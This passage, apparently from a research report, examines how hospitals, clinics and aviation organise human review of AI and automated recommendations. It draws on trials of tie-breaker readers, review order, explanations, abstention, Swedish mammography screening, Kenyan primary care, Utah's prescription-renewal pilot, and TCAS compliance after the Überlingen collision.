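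The comparison used ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. In four datasets, doctors diagnosed skin cancer or growths seen during colonoscopy. In the other six, people judged product and hotel reviews, news headlines and possibly faked videos, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. The tie-breaker arrangement was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

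The gain comes from the one-third of cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. The table gives the average results per 100 cases.

| | Disagreements | Right answers when people saw AI advice | Right answers with a tie-breaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7.1 (34%) | 14.9 (71%) |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10.4 (80%) | 6.1 (47%) |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

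As described earlier, people who received advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. A tie-breaker seeing the case for the first time has no earlier answer to defend. They will often reach the right answer, and so side with the AI when it is right.

Tie-breakers rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers because people and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If a harmless mole looks so much like a melanoma that the AI misclassifies it, a second dermatologist may well do the same. Using tie-breakers still helped overall because the AI was right more often than wrong when it disagreed with the reviewer.

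Some groups of doctors accept advice more often than these averages suggest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), dermatologists switched to the AI's right answer in 46% of the cases where they had been wrong, while those in Küper's experiment did so in 10%. A tie-breaker helps less where doctors already accept good corrections.

### When a tie-breaker is not enough

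Always following the AI would also have given 21 right answers in those 34 disagreements. By this rough calculation, the tie-breakers brought people up to the AI's accuracy on average, but not above it. If everyone's errors are independent, the accuracy of the arrangement is

$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H^2(1-p_{AI}) + p_H(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}$$

where $p_H$ is the accuracy of each person and $p_{AI}$ that of the AI. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the other two, only one of them is right and the tie-breaker agrees with that one. With people who are right in 75% of cases and an AI that is right in 85%, the result is 88%, better than the AI alone.

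Shared mistakes can remove that advantage. If the first person and the AI are both wrong in the same 10% of cases, and tie-breakers perform at the rates Berger and colleagues found, accuracy is about 83%. That is above the 79% people would reach with AI advice if they responded to it as in those datasets, but below the AI's 85%. The tie-breaker also adds less when the AI is much better. If the AI were right in 95% of cases, the arrangement would reach only 92%, even with independent errors.

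The method fails when people can barely do the task, as with the fake hotel reviews. A tie-breaker who is close to guessing rejects about half of the AI's good corrections, and the formula gives an accuracy of 70%, compared with 87% for the AI alone. On these reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy were about 6 percentage points more accurate than the tie-breaker arrangement.

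The choice of tie-breaker therefore matters a great deal. Berger and colleagues divided participants in five of the studies into thirds by their unaided accuracy. Compared with AI advice, results were 1 to 3.3 points worse when the tie-breaker came from the weakest third and 5.6 to 17 points better when the tie-breaker came from the strongest. They suggest giving the role to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases.

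Those cases still take up a lot of senior time. The share of cases that needed a tie-breaker ranged from about 20% for expert colonoscopists and 22% for book reviews to 49% for hotel reviews. A clinic that reads 1,000 scans and has disagreements on a third of them would need about 330 extra readings. That is a lot more work if one doctor now reads each scan, but less work if two doctors already read every scan.

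Berger and colleagues simulated tie-breaking by recombining data from experiments published between 2019 and 2024, using a computer to pair people who had judged the same case without AI. The "tie-breakers" didn't know that anyone had disagreed. In a hospital, a senior doctor who receives only disputed scans will expect each one to be difficult, and a first reader who knows that a colleague will resolve disagreements may take less care. Most of the participants were not doctors, and every task had a right or wrong answer. The results are good evidence for keeping judgements separate, but a hospital can't assume it would gain the same 4.45 points.

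### A procedure for disagreements

Pozzi and colleagues advise against any standard protocol, because disagreements have too many causes and both sides may be wrong. That is a good reason not to decide in advance who wins every dispute. A hospital can still decide in what order staff should look for the cause. The evidence supports something like this, although nobody has tested the whole sequence:

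1. If waiting would be dangerous, use the hospital's default for this type of case and continue checking while treatment starts.
2. Record both answers, and how sure the reviewer is, before anyone changes them.
3. Check that the AI received the right patient's data and that nothing important was missing or out of date. Correct any errors and run it again.
4. Work out whether the remaining disagreement is about facts, the weight of the evidence or the patient's values. If it is about values, ask the patient.
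5. If it is about a fact, look for a test that could settle it without too much risk or delay.
6. If there is no such test, ask a second reader, preferably a senior one, who has not seen either answer.
7. Once the second reader has recorded an answer, let the two people compare their reasons. The doctor responsible for the patient then decides, records why and later adds the outcome.

Staff should change the AI's inputs only when those inputs are wrong or incomplete. For example, they should add a missing history of bleeding, but they should not remove an accurate blood test because it leads to an unwelcome recommendation. Kempt and Nagel warn that a doctor who keeps adjusting an AI's settings until the result looks sensible will only confirm their existing beliefs.

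The second reader answers before any discussion because a person who has heard both sides can no longer give an independent view. The discussion afterwards still lets doctors explain their reasoning and change their minds, which Kempt and Nagel value in a second opinion. It also helps when a vote can't settle the matter because the second reader has proposed a third answer.

If no second reader is available, the reviewer's confidence can help settle the disagreement. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024) compared dermatologists with an AI on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. On the lesions they were least sure about, the dermatologists scored 51%, no better than guessing, while the AI scored 75%. On those they were surest about, the dermatologists scored 90% and the AI 82%. A hospital with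 similar results of its own could tell unsure reviewers to follow the AI and confident ones to keep their answer.

The AI's confidence score is a less reliable guide. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* explains that a model can give a probability of 0.94 and still be systematically wrong for certain patient groups or imaging devices. The score is based on patterns the model learned from its training data, which may have come from very different patients.

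In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist would first check that the AI's cancer flag was for this nodule and that the image was clear. If the image was unclear, a new scan might settle the question. If it was clear, a senior colleague would review the image without knowing what the endocrinologist or the AI had concluded. If the colleague also suspected cancer, the endocrinologist would have a strong reason to offer a biopsy.

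If the colleague sees a cyst, the vote is two to one against the AI, but that alone doesn't justify reassuring the patient, because counting votes gives a missed cancer and a needless biopsy the same weight. If the clinic's records showed that 10% of nodules with this combination of answers were malignant, a patient who wanted a biopsy at any risk above 5% should still have one.

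## How should review be arranged in hospitals and clinics?

Doctors can record their own judgement before seeing an AI's recommendation (human-first review) or see the recommendation from the start (AI-first review). In a randomised trial of the two orders, physicians who saw the AI's answer first did at least as well as those who judged first. Human-first review does guarantee that doctors have their own answer to compare with the AI's, which they need in order to look into a disagreement. It also addresses the concern that people tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen.

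### Who should answer first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. In the winter of 2024–25, each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. For each case, the physician listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Physician graders scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

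In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the case to the AI and could read its analysis before answering. In the human-first group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its analysis, and then kept or changed their answers. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

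| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians without AI (the human-first group's initial answers) | 75% |
| Human-first group, after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| AI-first group | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The human-first group still gained from seeing the AI's analysis on these parts. Their scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

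This AI was better than the unaided physicians, and the researchers planted no errors in its answers, so being drawn towards those answers mostly helped physicians. The trial did not test bad advice, which is where human-first review should be most useful. If AI-first review is 3 percentage points more accurate on cases with good advice, and human-first review is 10 points more accurate on cases with bad advice, the advice would need to be bad in more than 23% of cases for human-first review to be more accurate overall.

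Earlier research cited in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) also supports showing suggestions early. Diagnostic software made doctors more accurate if they saw its suggestions before forming their first ideas, but helped very little if they saw them afterwards.

The order affected the AI's answers too. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of human-first cases but only 3% of AI-first ones. The human-first doctors had pasted in their own answers, and these influenced the AI's analysis even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. If an AI repeats a doctor's mistaken diagnosis, the doctor gets no warning and may take the repetition for independent support. A hospital could avoid this by having the software analyse the patient's record in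 advance and hide the result until the doctor has answered.

Human-first review also takes longer. Physicians averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 in the AI-first group. That difference was not statistically significant, but six human-first physicians had departed from the procedure on at least one case. Without them, the gap grew from 57 to 92 seconds and was significant. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, the extra time would total 19 to 31 minutes. A radiologist who only has to click a category before seeing the AI's answer would lose much less time.

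Human-first review takes a few extra minutes, but it gives the hospital a record of what its doctors would have decided by themselves. The hospital needs that record to measure overreliance or to find out whether the doctors or the AI are usually right when they disagree. If local tests show that the AI is clearly more accurate than the staff, the hospital could use human-first review for a random tenth of cases and AI-first review for the rest. If nobody has tested the AI locally, human-first review is worth the extra minutes on every case.

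### Warning lights from other models

Whichever order a hospital chooses, it can add aids meant to make reviewers more critical. An aid is useful if it helps them tell correct AI recommendations from wrong ones, but not if it only makes them follow the AI less often.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a study by the team that ran the Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians, tested two aids for reviewers. It gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged across three language models from different families. The group with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4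 to 13.9).

The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it could only raise or lower physicians' overall trust in the AI. Only the traffic light could help them tell good recommendations from bad and identify the three cases to worry about. Because one group received both aids and the other received neither, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

The light is useful only if the rating models don't share the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time, and the light is red for 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A recommendation with a red light is then wrong 51% of the time, and one without a red light 7% of the time. If the rating models share many of the AI's errors, and the light is red for only 20% of its wrong answers, those figures become 26% and 14%, and physicians have much less reason to act on the light. Errors planted by researchers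 are probably easier for other models to detect than the AI's own, because the models may never have made them, so the gain in a real clinic could be smaller than 7.6 points.

### Forced reflection

Another approach, called "cognitive forcing", is to make reviewers think before they can accept a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with lay people choosing which ingredient to replace in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation. But people disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

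Human-first review also has people decide first, so the trial by Everett and colleagues was in effect a later test of this design, with physicians and a far more capable AI. It found no advantage in overall accuracy. The dermatologists in Küper's experiment also answered first, and they seldom adopted the AI's corrections. Forced reflection clearly can reduce reliance on AI, but the evidence that it helps people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones is weak. It is better suited to a tool whose errors do serious harm than to one that staff already ignore too often.

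### Explanations

A hospital can also ask the AI to explain its recommendations. Spitzer and colleagues tested three formats with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. About a quarter of the radiologists had no AI. Each of the others received either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

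| Format | AI's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

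The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. "Followed" means the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as the AI, which some would have given anyway.

Step-by-step reasoning brought the largest gain, but radiologists who read it followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation (last column). This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors find the AI's errors. Radiologists also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), which suggests that many did not check it closely.

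Part of the gain came from GPT-4 itself, which was more accurate when it had to reason step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the AI was right, still favoured the reasoning. The figures for wrong advice are rough because they come from only four to seven cases per format.

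The list of five diagnoses had a worse effect. Radiologists followed its first diagnosis nearly as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so the list seems to have made them worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop looking for other diagnoses. A hospital that wants an AI to broaden its doctors' thinking could show them the list only after they have written their own.

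### AI that gives no answer when it is unsure

An AI can also abstain, which means withholding a recommendation that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* describes an experiment with 259 clinicians treating patients with acute respiratory failure, who may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Withholding wrong predictions only partly restored the clinicians' accuracy, because they missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed when the AI abstained, compared with 31% without AI. The rate of unnecessary treatment was about the same in both situations.

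When the AI abstained, the software displayed a message that the model "defers to you". Some clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or may have paid more attention to the conditions that the AI did score. All the clinicians had first ticked a box confirming that they understood the AI was expressing no opinion. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 points among those who had, although the two groups also differed in age and profession. Practice with abstentions before a tool goes live might therefore help.

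The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction. A real system would show some wrong predictions, and clinicians might trust those more because the system had not withheld them.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that abstention can change how people treat the advice they do receive. In the experiment, 455 lay people made eight decisions about personal finance. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was judged beneficial. The AI then gave this group no advice on two decisions, which the researchers had picked at random.

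Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, 53% of those who had seen the AI abstain took the advice, compared with 38% of those who had not. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower for those who had seen the AI abstain (68% against 73%), but that difference could be due to chance. Because the advice was always good, the experiment measured how much people relied on it but could not measure whether they could tell good advice from bad. If specialists react like the self-described experts, a tool that abstains could help with underreliance, provided that the advice it gives is better.

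### Giving some cases to the AI and others to people

All of these aids assume that a person looks at every recommendation. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists in their study gained nothing on average from seeing the AI's probabilities, and proposed dividing the cases. The AI would decide those where it is confident, and a radiologist would decide the rest without seeing its answer. They argue that a radiologist adds little when the AI is confident, and that seeing an uncertain probability misled radiologists more than it helped them.

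In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Rajpurkar and Topol similarly argue for giving AI and radiologists separate roles. An AI could clear scans that are plainly normal while radiologists read the complex ones. They could also divide the work within a case. For example, the AI could collect the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or draft the report afterwards.

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 scans to show how dividing them can beat both the AI and the radiologist.

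| | 600 scans where the AI is confident | 400 other scans | Right answers in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI reads everything | 97% right | 65% right | 842 |
| Radiologist reads everything | 90% right | 80% right | 860 |
| AI reads the 600, radiologist the 400 | 97% right | 80% right | 902 |

The radiologist also has 600 fewer scans to read. But dividing the scans this way works only if the AI's confidence is justified. If a new scanner reduced the AI's accuracy on the "confident" scans to 85%, the divided system would get 830 right, fewer than the radiologist alone, and nobody would check the scans where the new errors occurred. A hospital that divides its cases therefore still needs people to read a random sample of the scans it leaves to the AI.

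### Mammography in Sweden

The largest trial of using AI to decide how much human review a case gets is MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to two groups in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard there. In the other group, a commercial AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

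Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the reading workload by 44% and that screening found 29% more cancers. The main question was whether fewer readings would miss more cancers, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

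| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported screening met that criterion. The trial did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, although newspaper headlines often report the 12% fall as fact.

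The sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation. They imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while 82 and 93 appeared between screenings. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, but some might never have harmed the woman. All 65 raise the AI group's sensitivity, because it is calculated only from cancers that screening finds or that appear between screenings.

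MASAI is still much stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments, because it followed real patients for two years and found no sign that reducing the second readings did harm. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test leaving low-risk mammograms to the AI alone. It also can't show whether the benefit came from the risk scores or the marks on the images. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method.

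### A safety net in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check its clinicians' work. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in medicine. AI Consult runs in the background while the officer fills in the patient's record, and shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. The officer can read the AI's suggestion and is free to ignore it. This is a form of human-first review, since the AI checks what the officer has already written.

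OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, studied an earlier version of it with Penda in 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), the study's paper, notes that these results depended on an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool.

In the randomised trial that followed, better records did not lead to measurably better health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool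 and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients get better on their own, which leaves little room for any tool to show an effect.

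The officers' responses to the red alerts may be another reason. A panel of family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4%.

These clinicians underused good advice, even though red alerts appeared only for critical concerns, which should limit alert fatigue. Unlike clinicians in the earlier study, they received no extra encouragement to use the advice. Penda could require officers to give a reason for overriding a red alert, while leaving yellow ones optional. Officers should still be free to refuse, because about 4% of the red alerts were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

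Agweyu and colleagues found no harm from the tool, which cost about four US cents per patient. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The tool gives a clinic with few senior doctors a cheap second check, even if its benefit to patients is small or still unproven.

### When can a clinic stop checking?

Some programmes plan to reduce human review as an AI builds a track record. In Utah, a company called Doctronic is testing an AI that renews existing prescriptions but may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the test covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Ordinary rules don't allow an AI to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according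 to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal has three phases. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians check the AI's output before it takes effect for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. Fortune (2026) describes a stricter first phase, in which physicians check 250 renewals for each category of medication, followed by checks on 10% of later cases. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug.

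Even 250 patients on the same drug would be too few to test reliably for rare errors. If physicians find no dangerous mistake in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 83. A mistake that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of not appearing in the first 250 and a 29% chance of not appearing in the first 1,250.

During the first five months of the pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI sent the other 28% to a physician. Physicians therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, and those renewals would have gone ahead without review.

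In any of those 6 or 7 cases, the physician may have been wrong rather than the AI. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that Doctronic had rated the risk from the reported disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at most. It also reported no serious safety incidents. But Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review.

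Utah's medical licensing board asked for the state's AI prescribing pilot to be suspended. The AI policy office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*). After five months, the pilot was still in its first phase. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has meanwhile approved pilots with other companies and that two large health systems have signed on.

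It is sensible to start with full review and reduce it gradually, but not after a fixed number of cases. A clinic should stop reviewing every recommendation for a type of drug only when the results rule out an unacceptable error rate, which takes far more cases for a blood thinner than for a skin cream. It should return to full review when the company changes the model, since the earlier results came from the old version. It should also keep checking a random sample indefinitely. If 10,000 prescription renewals a year include 10 dangerous ones, a 10% sample will contain about one of them, so a slow increase in errors would take a long time to notice. The clinic would have to rely on pharmacists' reports and patients' complaints to detect it sooner.

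### A sign-off form

A signature alone records very little about a review. A short form can preserve the reviewer's own judgement and give the hospital the information it needs to check its review process. In this invented example, a radiologist reads a chest CT scan on which an AI has flagged a small solid nodule in the lung.

| Field | The radiologist's entry |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Own judgement and confidence, before the AI's answer appears | Nodule of 7 mm, probably benign, 80% sure |
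| 2. AI's recommendation and software version | Suspicious, repeat the scan in three months, version 4.2 |
| 3. Evidence checked | Correct patient and scan. A 2021 scan from another hospital shows the same nodule at the same size |
| 4. Action: accept, revise or reject | Reject, no repeat scan |
| 5. Reason, if the first two answers differed | No growth in five years, and the AI did not receive the 2021 scan |
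| 6. What would show that this was wrong | A lung cancer diagnosis within two years |
| 7. Audit result | Blank until the audit |

The software should lock the first entry before it displays the AI's answer, or a busy radiologist will be tempted to fill it in after seeing the answer. If a hospital uses human-first review for only a sample of patients, the forms for the other patients would start at the second field.

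In the fifth field, the radiologist gives a reason after any disagreement, whichever side they take, so they have no incentive to accept the AI's answer just to avoid paperwork. They can skip this field if both answers agree, so most forms should take only a few seconds longer than a signature.

The radiologist's entry gives a fact that the AI did not have and that someone else can verify, so an auditor can later count how often reasons of that kind proved right. An entry that said only "clinical judgement" would not be useful in that field.

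### Auditing acceptances as well as overrides

An audit should cover accepted recommendations as well as overrides. Suppose staff accept 900 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations in a month and override the other 100, on a task with two possible answers. Auditors draw 50 cases at random from each group and judge them without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided. They find 2 wrong acceptances and 20 wrong overrides.

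Scaled up to the whole month, the audit results give 36 wrong acceptances, 40 wrong overrides and 60 right overrides. The AI alone would have been right 904 times, and the hospital was right 924 times with review. If the auditors had looked only at overrides, they would have seen that 40% were wrong and might have told staff to override less. They would also have missed all 36 wrong acceptances.

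One month of data is too little to make these numbers reliable. With 2 errors in 50, the true share of wrong acceptances could be between about 0.5% and 14%. After six months at the same rate, with 12 errors in 300, the range narrows to between about 2% and 7%. The hospital should keep separate figures for each type of recommendation, because an average can hide differences as large as those between types of drug alert.

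## How is sign-off organised in aviation, security screening and engineering?

Auditing decisions afterwards can't help pilots who are half a minute from a collision, so aviation requires them to accept the recommendation. Most airport screeners never see a real bomb, so audits can't show whether they would spot one, and screening relies on testing them. In engineering, the most dangerous error in a document may be a hazard that nobody wrote down, so work stops until someone independent has approved it.

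### Climb or descend

Large passenger aircraft carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011*, as amended in 2025, requires TCAS or its successor, ACAS Xa, on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes or are authorised to carry more than 19 passengers. TCAS follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, but pilots have the same choice as they would with an AI recommendation.

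The US aviation regulator explains the system in the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024). TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, which are radio devices that reply to its signals. It then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest, which is roughly

$$\tau = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

At normal cruising heights, the collision-avoidance system TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb", "descend" or "level off", 35 seconds before the aircraft would meet. Two aircraft closing at 720 knots would then be 7 nautical miles apart. Near the ground, pilots may get only 15 seconds. A warning about the traffic usually comes some seconds before the advisory.

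If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate. One usually detects the threat slightly earlier, chooses a direction and transmits its choice, and the other chooses the opposite direction. If both choose at the same moment and their directions clash, the system with the higher identification number reverses its choice.

A climb or descend advisory calls for a vertical speed of about 1,500 feet per minute, or 500 feet in 20 seconds. If two aircraft start at the same height and both crews obey, one climbs and the other descends, and they will be 1,000 feet apart after 20 seconds at that speed. If one crew ignores its advisory and stays level, the aircraft will be 500 feet apart. If one crew does the opposite of its advisory, both aircraft climb or both descend, and they stay at the same height.

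The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, which reproduces the European rule, requires pilots to follow a collision-avoidance advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. An impending stall or a warning of high ground ahead could justify an exception, but a pilot's belief that the advisory is unnecessary does not.

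### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening, two aircraft were approaching each other at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Tupolev taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, the other a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders.

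One controller in Zurich was working at two radar stations while a colleague rested. Because of maintenance, the screen was not showing its usual conflict warnings. The controller noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after the controller began that instruction, TCAS issued a "climb" advisory in the Tupolev and a "descend" advisory in the Boeing.

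The Tupolev's crew had just started to descend when the copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller, who then repeated the instruction to descend. The crew continued down. TCAS next issued an advisory to climb faster, and the copilot objected again. The Boeing's pilots were following their own advisory to descend, and the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

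The controller's instruction was a poor second opinion, because the controller did not know about either advisory and missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending. The controller also said the other aircraft was to the Tupolev's right, when it was to the left. But the Tupolev crew had some reason to obey, because their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Three months after the accident, it recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them.

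### Why pilots don't get to choose

The rule exists mainly because pilots have no time for a useful check. The FAA notes that a crew may not be able to judge in real time whether an advisory is valid. Pilots can misjudge another aircraft's height, especially when they can't see the horizon, and the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

The system also has to be good enough to justify this obedience, and regulators test it before aircraft may use it. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, reports simulations in which the newer ACAS Xa reduced the probability of a near collision by about 20% compared with the current version of TCAS. ACAS Xa also produced fewer unnecessary alerts.

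The two aircraft's manoeuvres also have to be coordinated. According to the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, a crew that ignores a coordinated advisory restricts the choices of the other aircraft's system, which then becomes less effective than it would be against an aircraft without TCAS.

Only a minority of encounters involve such coordination. In a year of European radar data, both aircraft received an advisory in 172 of 1,084 encounters, or 16%. In the others, the reasons to obey are that time is short and the system is good. But a pilot can't count on the other aircraft to stay on its course, so one rule for every advisory makes sense.

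### Do pilots follow the advisories?

The radar data come from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL of 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal to pilots and controllers, quotes the study's most alarming result, that pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly and went the opposite way in 34%.

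Those figures depend on a strict method that checks an aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory, regardless of its vertical speed before. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the pilot receives an advisory to level off. The standard allows the pilot five seconds to react, and a normal response then reduces the climb by about 480 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is therefore still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. The method can count this as going the opposite way, although the pilot has responded properly.

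Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method, which accounts for the reaction time and the starting speed. They applied it to 894 advisories to climb, descend or level off. The table combines their figures into two groups.

| Response after eight seconds | Climb or descend (270) | Level off (624) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed | 31% | 65% |
| Right direction, but too weak | 39% | 28% |
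| No response | 23% | 2% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | 0% |
| Stronger than required | 3% | 4% |

By this measure, very few pilots repeat the Tupolev crew's mistake. But pilots did not measurably respond to nearly a quarter of advisories to climb or descend, even though the rule is very clear. In the closest encounters, the aircraft passed an average of about 460 feet apart vertically when pilots followed the advisory and about 280 feet apart when they did not respond. These averages are rough because they come from only 7 and 26 cases, respectively.

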